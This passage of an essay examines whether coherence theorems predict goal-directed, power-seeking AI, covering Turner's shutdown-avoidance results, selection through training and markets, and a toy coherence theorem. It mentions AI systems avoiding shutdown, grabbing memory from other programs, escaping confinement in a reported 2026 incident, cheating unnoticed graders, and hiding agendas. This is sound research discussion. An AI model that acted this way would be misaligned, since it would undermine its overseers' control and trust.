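She also doesn't claim that the force is strong. People still make Allais's pair of choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She treats this as only limited evidence that the force is weak, since computers have quickly gained abilities that took humans that long to develop, and hypocrisy may have been useful to social animals. AI Impacts acknowledges that the force may often be too weak to matter.

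### Weak goals and strong goals

Shah replied in the comments that he had objected only to inferring an agent's goals from its intelligence. He thought the case for coherence "goes through fine" if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but this assumption already gives the agent goals. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that supplies specialist knowledge on request, wouldn't care about anything. He also thought it questionable at best to say that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cared about anything.

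Grace responded by distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, and strongly has them if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The force she describes acts on agents that already have weak goals. It probably vanishes where there are no goals at all, and nobody knows how strong it is elsewhere. Shah agreed, and said he found the step from intelligence to weak goals relatively weak. A year later, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) stated the argument with this condition, writing that coherence may make systems that have some goal-directedness more strongly goal-directed over time.

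This leaves much less to argue about, because the prediction now applies only to AI systems that already have weak goals. We need some other reason to think that a given system has them. Shah meant his essay to limit which arguments could support an estimate, and he didn't expect it to change anyone's estimate very much. However, someone who had been 99 percent confident just because of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem should become less confident.

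He also wanted to set aside the term "goal-directed" and describe the worrying kind of system more exactly. Such a system considers many plans, predicts their consequences, scores them by some simple measure and carries out the winner. A program that only predicted the consequences of plans and explained them in terms people could understand would be very useful without working this way. He granted that some programs of that kind would be more coherent than others, but he saw little connection between a program's coherence and whether it takes over the world.

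### Preferences that nobody has located

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had judged Shah broadly correct in 2019, thought that Grace's reply relied on a notion of preference that nobody had defined. A behavioral definition infers an agent's preferences from its choices, so Shah's construction still applies. An internal definition identifies preferences with something in the mechanism that produces those choices. Grace needs an internal definition because the contented couple and the deadlocked couple behave the same way.

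In a footnote, though, she suggests that part of an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this is again a behavioral test. The test is also close to the usual description of goal-directed behavior, so an agent that passes it already has goals to some degree.

Ngo compared expected utility to the health points in video games. A character loses points when injured and dies at zero, and one could prove theorems about the points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't tell us what a person's health points are. Another commenter answered that such points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo accepted this, but he thought the points would be a poor guide for someone designing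 an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and tissues. He thought that reasoning about the design of AI in terms of utilities was a similar mistake.

Ngo's 2019 criticism explains why watching a system's behavior won't easily fill the gap. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences at a single moment over hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, while the forecast concerns choices an AI system makes over time with imperfect information. Ngo tried to extend the definition of coherence to that setting, and found that an observer is as free to choose which beliefs to attribute to a system as which outcomes it prefers. For example, a man who carries an umbrella on dry days and leaves it at home on wet ones may like getting wet, or he may hate it and trust a weather forecast that is always wrong. After any finite number of choices, an observer can find some initial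 beliefs, however bizarre, that make all of them sensible. So even if we knew that a machine wanted money, we couldn't say what it would do without knowing what it believed.

We could try to exclude the bizarre cases. Ngo considered requiring agents to have reasonable beliefs, excluding those that are indifferent to too much, and describing outcomes only by features that people find important. But these conditions are informal and no theorem includes them, and Ngo concluded that the mathematics no longer supported the prediction once people added them. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

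None of this shows that Grace is wrong. Ngo complained that he didn't know what her claim meant. The example of the parked cars is a fair response, because we would bet differently on the two couples without defining "preference". But we would do so only because we know what the couples want. For an AI system, someone has to find whatever corresponds to the argument in the second car, and a trained model's preferences are much harder to measure.

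### The odds depend on what gets a utility

Even if we settle what preferences are, we can't assign probabilities to an agent's behaviors just by assuming that it is coherent. We also have to say how likely each utility function is. With a coin, by contrast, assuming that it is fair is enough to assign a probability to every sequence of tosses.

Suppose a machine makes three choices in a building, each between left and right. If it goes left first, it ends up in a dark closet whatever it does next. If it goes right first, its other two choices lead to the kitchen (left, left), the garden (left, right) or the garage (right, then either way). The eight possible histories, or sequences of choices, end in only four rooms. The machine has an accurate map and maximizes a utility function that we don't know.

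If each of the eight histories has an independent random utility between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the best. Four begin with left and four with right, so each first action is best with probability 1/2. The same is true of each later choice. Under this distribution, a typical expected utility maximizer behaves as if it tossed a coin at every step, much like Shah's robot.

If utility instead depends only on the final room, and each of the four rooms has an independent random utility, then each room is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so going right first is best with probability 3/4. Coherence does predict something here, because a machine that moved at random would go right only half the time. Seeing the machine go right should multiply our odds that it is a maximizer rather than a random mover by (3/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1.5. Under the first distribution,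 the same observation would leave the odds unchanged.

Two other distributions show how much the answer depends on which one we choose. In one, utility depends on what the machine sees, in order. Every history in the dark closet looks the same to it, while the four routes on the right all look different. In the other, utility depends on the final state, which includes the direction the machine faces in the closet, and each of the four histories there leaves it facing a different wall.

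| What has its own random utility | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right | Chance that going right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each history, including actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Each sequence of views | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Each final room | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Each final room, plus the wall it faces in the closet | 4 | 3 | 3/7 |

The last row reverses the prediction just by counting a difference that most people would ignore. This is an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and coherence doesn't determine which division to use.

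### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, including Shah, 2019) proves general results of the same kind as the 3/4. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward that depends only on the state. It defines power, roughly, as the best an agent could do from a state, averaged over possible reward functions. In our building, the closet gives an average of 1/2, while a free choice among the other three rooms gives 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1.

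The theorems define "most" reward functions by counting rearrangements of utilities, without assuming a particular random draw. Four different utilities, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. Six of these put the 9 in the closet, and the other 18 put it in one of the rooms on the right. Going right is therefore best in three-quarters of the arrangements, whichever four different numbers are used. The original theorems guaranteed only that at least half of the arrangements favor the side with more options. In an appendix, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters for a small example with one dead end. The appendix also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states would make dying immediately the best choice for the player in the video game Pac-Man.

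A machine that has been shut down often has nowhere else to go, like the one in the closet. Turner and colleagues therefore concluded that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. This result assumes that the agent is optimal, observes the whole state, and maximizes only its long-run average reward. It also weights every arrangement equally. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some arrangements than others, since designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but they answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that counting arrangements can't establish.

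The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. Turner later pointed out that it disappears if utility can depend on the full history of observations and actions. In a deterministic environment like our building, we can then swap the utilities of the left-hand and right-hand histories, which turns every function that favors going left into one that favors going right. Turner concluded that in the settings his theorems cover, coherence is evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open, but that it provides no such evidence when preferences are over full histories.

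He has since become much more skeptical about applying these results. In 2023 he added a note to a companion essay, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that the essay gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does. Reward shapes a system during training but doesn't necessarily become the trained system's goal. Correctly counting reward functions may therefore be of little help in predicting the goals that systems end up with.

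### Starting from ignorance

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict about an agent if we know almost nothing about its goals. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to one of several outcomes. Tarsney calls the agent's utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution in which swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

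An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some others, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it helped with whatever the agent wanted. But as Tarsney admits, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so they rarely meet either condition.

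He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict the random agent's choices. Suppose the four rooms are now prizes in a lottery. One option lets the agent exclude one room and receive each of the other three with probability 1/3. The other lets it choose one room to receive with probability 1/2, with a probability of 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Utilities of the four rooms | Strike out one room | Raise one room to 1/2 |
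|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad room, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good room. A distribution can have all three of Tarsney's properties and consist almost entirely of either type, so we need to know more about where the agent's goals came from to predict its choice.

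Tarsney finds a partial exception in near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in his model would want this power unless they already expected something very good or had to give up too much to try for it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the argument about future AI systems if they have many rivals and no realistic chance of getting anything close to such power.

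Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and is skeptical of the usual argument that optimization will produce such agents. His main results leave out agents that care about their own actions as well as outcomes. Some of these agents might be averse to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we don't know an agent's preferences, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction. That is reasonable in that case, but developers can try to train an aversion into the systems they build.

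### Choosing a distribution

The distribution over histories favors no action, but it is a strange assumption to make about any real system. After only fifty choices between left and right, it requires the machine's utility function to contain more than a quadrillion unrelated numbers. The distribution over final states avoids this problem, but it excludes every agent that cares how it gets to a result, including the runner who wants to win fairly. Assuming that agents probably care about simple things seems more realistic than either, although Shah thinks this assumes goal-directedness from the start. Grace expects AI systems to begin by caring about money, points and clicks. That is a claim about how people build and train these systems, so it needs evidence from that process.

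## How training and competition select for consistent use of resources

Developers decide which behavior to reward when they train an AI system, and customers later decide which finished systems to keep using. Both processes could remove wasteful behavior even if the system never examines its own preferences. Grace noted that agents could become coherent this way, through design or "selection procedures directed at success", but analyzed only agents that reform themselves. Selection requires a measurable difference between agents, so we can start with a kind of waste that an outsider could detect.

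### Five lives for the price of one

Suppose a hospital spends $500,000 to save one life in its heart ward, while its infectious disease ward refuses treatments that would save lives for $100,000 each. The same $500,000 could have saved five people in the second ward, so the hospital has given up four lives for no benefit.

We can make this criticism without knowing how much the hospital values a life. It assumes only that money is limited and can go to either ward, and that saving more people is better than saving fewer. Money is a resource here, meaning something measurable and limited that is useful for many different ends.

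To stop the waste, the hospital can move money from the heart ward to the other one. The heart ward drops its most expensive treatments first, while the other ward uses up its cheapest ones, so the two costs per life approach each other. Let f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂) be the numbers of lives the wards save with budgets x₁ and x₂. If returns diminish and both wards get some money, the hospital saves the most people when

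f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = λ,

where f′ is the number of extra lives per extra dollar. The hospital then has the same price for a life, 1/λ, in both wards.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital that wants both to save lives and to spare patients weeks of pain. Suppose the heart ward could save one more life by giving up 10 pain-free weeks, and the other ward could provide 30 more pain-free weeks by saving one life fewer. If both did this, the hospital would save as many people as before and spare patients another 20 weeks of pain. Once no such improvement remains, both wards must be trading lives against pain at the same rate. With diminishing returns, the hospital's spending then maximizes a weighted sum of the two aims. The weights can be any positive numbers, as long as they are the same in every ward.

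We could still use Shah's recipe to describe the original hospital as maximizing utility, by assigning a utility of 1 to the exact history in which one ward overspends and the other turns patients away. But once we agree to judge the hospital by lives saved and dollars spent, we can't use that utility function, because saving five lives is better than saving one, whichever ward the patients are in.

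### What counts as a resource

John Wentworth, who later published the toy coherence theorem with Lorell, argued in a discussion with Shah that a coherence theorem turns a notion of resources and outcomes for some system into a notion of utility maximization. Anyone can describe any system as a maximizer this way, but for most systems they have to start from a trivial notion of resources. He therefore called the claim that all behavior can be rationalized as utility maximization "wildly misleading".

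Wentworth's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in search of food and has to use limited resources efficiently. Suppose biologists saw one repeatedly swim away from a patch of sugar and back again. If energy is scarce and food is what matters, the bacterium is wasting energy. The biologists might then discover that the detour avoids a toxin, or that energy was plentiful where its ancestors lived. Wentworth welcomed wrong predictions like this because we would learn something from them about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it, and might find a better theorem.

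Wentworth also thought that appealing to preferences over histories works less well when we know what a system would do in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that utility maximization isn't vacuous given such knowledge, but asked how anyone could get it for an AI system if all they know is that the system is intelligent. Shah's recipe already starts from a complete policy, so the extra knowledge has to cover more than actions. For example, it could include which of two specified outcomes the system would choose.

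Shah conceded almost everything about concrete systems and kept his objection only to the abstract argument. He expected Wentworth to ask why anyone would reason so abstractly, and said that if so, Wentworth wasn't in his intended audience. Wentworth found this fair and thought they basically agreed, but he still worried that many readers had come away thinking coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

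Biologists can say what counts as a resource for *E. coli* because they know what its ancestors needed to survive. The natural way to identify what counts as a resource for an AI system is to examine the process that trained it.

### Graded on results

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. In a 2026 comment under Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that this process makes the vacuity objection irrelevant in practice. He repeated the example of the trader who pays to go in circles, then claimed that strategies that go in circles will score poorly in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes. He thought natural selection does the same to animals, which is why in daily life they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

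Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that an agent could have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades. He answered that reinforcement learning "would crush out infinite preferences over histories like that." He also argued that sufficiently incoherent AI systems couldn't have hacked their way out of confinement, as AI systems did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

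This argument is about which policies survive training, whereas Shah's recipe is about which utility functions exist. It also offers an answer to the question of who fixes the description of outcomes. Developers choose how to score a system before they see what it learns, much as a shop sets its prices before the shopper arrives. If a delivery robot earns a point for each package that reaches its address, it gets no extra credit for carrying one around the block three times, however distinctive the resulting history. (One reply to Yudkowsky accepted this but pointed out that it relies on an additional premise, that the agent cares about outcomes.)

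Training pushes harder against going in circles when circling loses more reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Many training algorithms discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. If we count delay from when the robot would arrive by the direct route, that route earns 1, and a route with one needless three-step loop earns 0.99³, or about 0.970. With no discount and no penalty for each step, both routes earn 1.

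Suppose a large population starts with half its robots making the loop and half going straight. In each generation, both types multiply in proportion to their returns.

| Discount factor per step | Return with one three-step loop | Generations until under 1 percent make the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 153 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9997 | about 15,300 |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | never |

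Like selective breeding, training algorithms respond to differences in score, and there is no difference in the last row. Developers usually have a reason to penalize delay, because computing time costs money. But a loop that the robot makes after reaching the door lowers its score only if each step is penalized.

Chance can also hide a small reduction in return. Suppose both types of robot reach the door only half the time, for reasons unrelated to the loop. Their average returns are then 0.5 and about 0.485, and we would need about 8,800 runs of each type for the gap to be twice its standard error.

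A robot that circles forever is much easier to eliminate, because it never reaches the door and so earns nothing even without a discount. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against the infinite preference he mentions, which would keep an agent circling no matter how much it loses. An agent that circles once and moves on may go unpunished for a long time.

### Competition among firms and traders

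Competition might eliminate wasteful AI systems that training has not corrected, if customers abandon them for efficient ones. Economists have debated a similar claim about firms and investors since the mid-twentieth century. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximize profits (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey of the debate, *Market Competition and Selection*). In his account, firms don't have to calculate their best policy, because those that happen to follow it grow, while the others lose their capital and disappear.

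Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made the more careful claim that a firm needs only some profit to survive, which means doing better than its actual competitors. He compares this to a race, which somebody wins even if every runner dawdles. If every hospital in a city overpays in one ward and turns patients away in another, none will fall behind a better one.

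One participant in the 2026 discussion imagined a similar case, in which a class of high-school students trade pretend shares and care only about making the prices show their favorite funny numbers, so nobody takes the easy profits. Another replied that the students would soon run out of pretend money, and whoever traded consistently would dominate the market. But this would happen only if some student wanted the money, because, as Blume and Easley note, selection can act only on types of behavior that are already present.

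Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it can reinforce only behavior the system has tried. If a robot has never tried the direct route to the door, the training algorithm has no higher score to compare with the loop's.

Alchian also imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. Soon everyone still moving is on that road, and an economist who knows where the gasoline is could have predicted this without knowing anything about the travelers. If the stations move to another road, travelers stranded on that road can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed roads.

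This helps anyone who wants to predict behavior without knowing people's intentions. But the travelers who kept going weren't looking for gasoline. Selection made them look purposeful when they were only driving straight ahead. Nothing in the example suggests that they would turn toward a station at the next junction, so a forecast that assumed they were seeking gasoline would fail there.

Long survival may not even show that the survivor was well suited to its surroundings. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. Alchian reports that a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if heirs carried on the game. (The standard formula gives closer to 80 and 8.) So a firm that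 has lasted a century may just have been lucky, if enough firms started out.

### Coherent traders who go broke

In some settings, selection eliminates perfectly coherent agents. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and anyone can bet on heads at even odds. A gambler's utility is the amount of money she has. She maximizes expected utility by betting everything on every toss, which raises her expected wealth by 20 percent each time. But she loses everything the first time the coin lands tails, so her chance of having any money after ten tosses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

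The second gambler always bets a fifth of his money because somebody once told him to. In the long run, his wealth grows by about 2 percent per toss. He will almost certainly outlast the first gambler, even though she obeys every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and he may have no stable preferences. His rule is the Kelly rule for this bet, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. A person with logarithmic utility of wealth would also choose it. Selection here favors that utility function, or any habit that produces the same bets.

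Asset markets are more complicated because the traders' own choices set the odds. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that even there, if one trader's rule always gives a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other trader's, that trader eventually owns everything. Some rational rules don't always give the highest growth rate, and Blume and Easley conclude that traders who use them can lose out to traders whose rules are not rational.

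Firms have the same difficulty. The survey describes work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that choose how much of their earnings to pay out to their owners. A firm that maximizes the expected present value of these payments never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts it. The rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving differ from those that maximize expected profits.

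The best-known positive result is about the accuracy of beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied markets in which consumers differ in their beliefs and in how much they discount the future. In complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, these two traits alone determine who survives, and attitudes to risk don't matter as long as total consumption stays within fixed limits.

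An example shows how this happens. Two traders with logarithmic utility start with equal consumption and trade claims on the tosses of a fair coin. Anna believes the coin is fair, while Ben believes it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each trader buys more consumption in the futures that he or she considers likelier than the other does. Every head therefore multiplies Anna's consumption relative to Ben's by 0.5/0.6, and every tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. After 50 heads and 50 tails, she consumes

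(0.5/0.6)⁵⁰ × (0.5/0.4)⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7

times as much as he does. After 500 of each, the ratio is more than 700 million to one.

A difference in patience can reverse the result. If Anna discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per toss and Ben by 0.98, each toss also multiplies the ratio of her consumption to his by 0.95/0.98. After the first hundred tosses she consumes only about a third as much as he does, and her share tends to zero even though her beliefs are correct.

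Anna and Ben both maximize expected utility from the start. In this theorem, the market selects for accurate beliefs and patience among agents that are already coherent, so it can't explain how they became coherent. The theorem is sometimes summarized as "markets reward rationality," which wrongly makes it sound like support for the coherence forecast.

The result also depends on complete markets. Without them, irrationally optimistic traders can push up asset prices until rational traders save less. Saving less is optimal for the rational traders, but it can gradually eliminate them. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection can fail when consumption grows too quickly or when discount factors are correlated with beliefs. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that selection works if traders' endowments are bounded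 or if their relative risk aversion (how strongly they avoid gambles over a given share of their wealth) is bounded, but that the result doesn't extend much further.

### Mixed populations

Inconsistent agents may also survive because consistent ones benefit them. Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, models a market of disciplined traders and traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the others' pricing mistakes. Their trading also makes it easier to buy and sell, and it keeps prices closer to their true values, which reduces the others' losses.

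Let x be the share of disciplined traders. In Zhang's numerical example, each type grows at the following rate.

Disciplined: 1 + (1 − x) − 0.4

Rule of thumb: 1 + 0.6x

The 0.4 is the extra cost of disciplined trading, such as gathering and processing information. The two rates are equal when x is 0.375. When disciplined traders are rarer than this, there are plenty of mistakes to exploit and the disciplined share rises, and when they are more common, there are fewer mistakes and it falls. Selection therefore keeps both kinds of trader in the market, which settles with 37.5 percent disciplined.

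Cheaper AI trading would reduce the 0.4 and raise the disciplined share. In the example, though, the rule-of-thumb traders disappear only if disciplined trading becomes cheaper than theirs by at least 0.6. Zhang also considers a market where each type mainly harms the other, which might happen if many traders used similar data and models. A mixed market is then unstable, and which type takes over depends on which side of a threshold the market starts from. The model hasn't been fitted to data, so we can't use it to estimate how many inconsistent traders real markets will keep, but it does show that fierce competition isn't enough to remove them.

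*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) describes a more dramatic failure, in which an unforeseen change in the economy ruins all the rational investors at once. These investors analyze the market correctly, so they all buy the same diversified portfolio. The irrational investors each put everything into one asset chosen at random. The rational investors do better for long periods, but when the change comes, the only survivors are the few irrational investors who happen to hold the right asset. The model illustrates how a sensible choice can become dangerous when everybody makes it, though the result relies on rare shocks that wipe out a diversified portfolio.

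The economic results support a limited version of the selection argument. We should expect agents that repeatedly waste a lot of resources to lose ground when a better competitor is present. But the results don't support the general claim that whatever survives will maximize expected utility.

### What training leaves alone

The selection argument has a further problem when we use it to predict how a trained system will behave in new situations, because training affects only the behavior that comes up during training. Suppose a program allocates money within one hospital ward at a time, and developers score it on how many lives it saves in that ward with that ward's budget. It may learn to spend each budget very well, but it never has to choose between wards, so nothing discourages it from paying $500,000 to save a life in one ward while refusing to pay $100,000 to save one in another. Similarly,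 the fruit trader's circular preferences cost nothing if no dealer ever offers the swap that completes the circle.

Selection is also weak in situations that rarely arise. If a policy has the chance to make the three-step loop in only one run out of 10,000, its average loss is about 0.000003 per run. Other differences between policies will usually affect the score far more.

Policies can also score the same in training but behave differently later. In a warehouse with a blue line painted along the shortest route to the loading dock, one robot might learn to find the shortest route and another to follow the line, and both would earn identical scores. If someone later repainted the line as a closed loop, the first robot would still reach the dock, but the second would circle until its battery ran out, even though training had always penalized driving in circles.

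Yudkowsky could reply that developers should train robots in many warehouses with lines that lead to different places. That would eliminate the line follower, and his argument is more persuasive for current AI systems, which developers train on a variety of tasks, than for a robot trained in a single warehouse. But varied training distinguishes between two policies only if it includes, by design or by chance, a situation in which they score differently. The less a new situation resembles training, the less we can infer from the scores about which policy the system learned.

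Training need not remove every preference about histories, only those that lower the score. For example, a runner may want to win fairly. If cheating is quicker and the graders never notice it, training will weaken that preference, just as it would weaken a preference for going in circles. If honest and dishonest methods score equally well, the preference may survive. If the graders check how the runner won and punish cheating, training will strengthen it. The score then depends on the history, so a system trained on it could learn preferences about more than the final result.

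### Using a resource and wanting more of it

Efficient use of resources doesn't imply the behavior that worries writers on AI risk, which is seeking ever more money, computing power or control. A hospital that spends a million dollars perfectly may not try to raise a second million. Whether selection favors fundraising depends on the hospital's ability to raise money and the effect of the extra money on its score. If a regulator ranks hospitals by lives saved per dollar, and the cheapest ways to save lives run out first, a larger budget could lower the score.

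Commenters on Shah's essay made the same point about chess. Programs now play chess far better than people and use their computing time well, but one commenter noted that nobody had seen them shut down other programs on the same computer to get more computing time. Another replied that a chess program using tree search would never find this strategy, though one that learned by an evolutionary process might.

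A third commenter described how even a program like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines tree search with learning, could accidentally learn to take memory from other programs. The program examines possible moves by building a tree of positions, which takes memory. If the computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The chess program could then build a larger tree and play better. Over many games, training might reinforce a habit of building very wide trees early on, even if the program had no representation of other programs.

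The scenario is hypothetical, and its author conceded that the benefit might be too noisy for some versions of the program to learn from. It requires a carelessly set memory limit, an operating system that shuts down the right programs, and enough games for the advantage to show up in the scores. Under those conditions, selection would favor acquiring a resource. Even then, the result would be a habit that works on one kind of computer, much like the travelers' habit of driving straight ahead. A system that sought memory itself would find other ways to get it when that habit stopped working.

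Longer and more open-ended tasks narrow this gap. If developers give a system many tasks in which extra money or computing power would help, and many different ways to get these resources, no single habit will do well on every task. A system that can recognize a useful resource and plan how to get it would score higher. This prediction is plausible for that kind of training, but it would fail for systems that always work with a fixed budget.

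### Coherent minds or coherent tasks

The pseudonymous AI writer 1a3orn doubts that making a system more capable will make it more coherent. 1a3orn roughly defines a coherent mind as one that has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times. People try to become more capable by earning money, befriending the powerful or taking courses, whereas they try to become more coherent by going for long walks to work out what they really want, or by taking psychedelic mushrooms. These activities differ, and some seem opposed.

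1a3orn suggests a reason for this. Any mind has limited computing power to divide between learning about the world, which is mostly what makes it capable, and understanding and changing itself, which it must do to become coherent. Children and language models also learn to act by absorbing a great deal from others, long before they can reflect on what they have absorbed. They end up with tangled habits that neither they nor anyone else can easily inspect. 1a3orn considers these arguments suggestive but not conclusive.

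Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence" means. One commenter replied that it mostly means not choosing actions that get you less of everything you want, which is close to avoiding dominated strategies. By this definition, most effective people are fairly coherent most of the time, even if they want many unrelated things, including enough leisure to avoid burning out. The coherence theorems need only this weaker property. 1a3orn's argument therefore doesn't count against the theorems, only against the idea that avoiding waste will give a mind a single unified purpose.

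Thane Ruthenis replied to 1a3orn that the need for coherence comes from the task rather than from the mind doing it. A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time, and whatever completes it has to direct them all at the result without repeatedly changing course and undoing its own work. The longer and more varied the task, the more closely the process resembles an agent with that task as its goal. Ruthenis pointed out that AI companies are working hard to produce this kind of coherence because they are eager to do well on a benchmark from the evaluator METR that measures how long a task their systems can complete.

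1a3orn basically agreed, and had already suggested that a defender should expect coherent processes instead of coherent minds. A company can spend ten years building a bridge even though its engineers want different things and many of them leave before the end. Similarly, a language model might work steadily toward whatever its instructions specify in one run and toward something different in the next. Each run would be coherent relative to its task, but this wouldn't imply that the model has a goal of its own that persists across runs. 1a3orn noted that many accounts of AI risk depend on such goals.

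Ruthenis thought such goals would tend to emerge anyway. If some parts of a mind plan for the long term and others don't, he expected the parts that plan to shape its future behavior, control the short-sighted parts and bargain with one another. 1a3orn was more doubtful about this step, arguing that data and surroundings usually affect how a mind develops more than its current state does. They might reward short-term habits, and other parts of the mind might combine against a part that was too single-minded. People also tend to distrust anyone who pursues a distant goal without firm rules for how to pursue it. These outcomes depend on how developers train and use the system, so Ruthenis's claim about minds needs much more evidence than his claim about tasks.

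In the same discussion, a researcher who studies how language models keep secrets distinguished pursuing a goal consistently from keeping a secret under questioning. Commercial pressure favors consistent pursuit of goals, because an extremely capable system would have to pursue a goal for a long time and resist attempts to trick it, for example into emptying its own bank account, to be as valuable as people hope. A system with a hidden agenda would also need to keep its secret under questioning, and most useful tasks don't train that ability. If developers trained a model to deny knowing who won the 2024 US elections, the researcher expected that a determined questioner could still get the answer without much difficulty, and saw no reason why smarter models would do much better.

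## A theorem about agents that care only about a later state

Ruthenis argued that whatever completes a long task must be coherent. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes a related idea precise for an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some fixed later time. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies can't be optimal for such an agent unless it is indifferent between all the states it might end up in. The proof involves no trades or dealer, so it avoids the common objection to coherence arguments that in real life nobody would try to exploit the agent, or that the agent would notice and change its behavior.

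### Working backward from the end

Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent sees the entire state of the world and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the next state, without any randomness. The policy can depend on the time as well as the state, but the agent has no memory apart from the state. Each final state has a value, and earlier states and actions add nothing to it. If every final state has the same value, all policies are optimal, so the theorem excludes these "uniform" values.

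An earlier state matters only because of where it can lead. Let V(S, t) be the highest final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. At time T this is simply the value of S. Before that,

V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

We can therefore compute the values one step at a time, starting at the end. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest V among those it can reach next.

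Wentworth's companion essay, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, illustrates this with a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. A move that doesn't apply, or that would leave the range, changes nothing. Only the final number earns points. If the score equals the final number, then having 97 with one turn left is worth 99 points, because the best move is to add 2.

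A player who has 23 can turn it into 22, 25 or 70, or keep it at 23. So the value of 23 on any turn must equal the highest value that any of those four numbers has on the next turn. This holds however many points each final number is worth. If a player has written down a value of 40 for 23 on this turn and a value of 55 for 25 on the next, we can tell the player has made a mistake without knowing the scoring. Wentworth thinks people's learned values often contain this kind of mistake, for example when someone absorbs the idea that spreading a certain message is important, whether or not it serves anything else they want.

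### Conflicting choices force ties

Suppose that states X and Y can both lead to either A or B at time t. The policy goes to A from X and to B from Y. If the policy is optimal, its choice at X implies that V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t), and its choice at Y implies that V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t). So A and B have the same value at time t.

An optimal policy that starts from A finishes in a final state worth V(A, t), and one that starts from B finishes in a final state worth V(B, t). Since V(A, t) = V(B, t), the two final states are worth the same.

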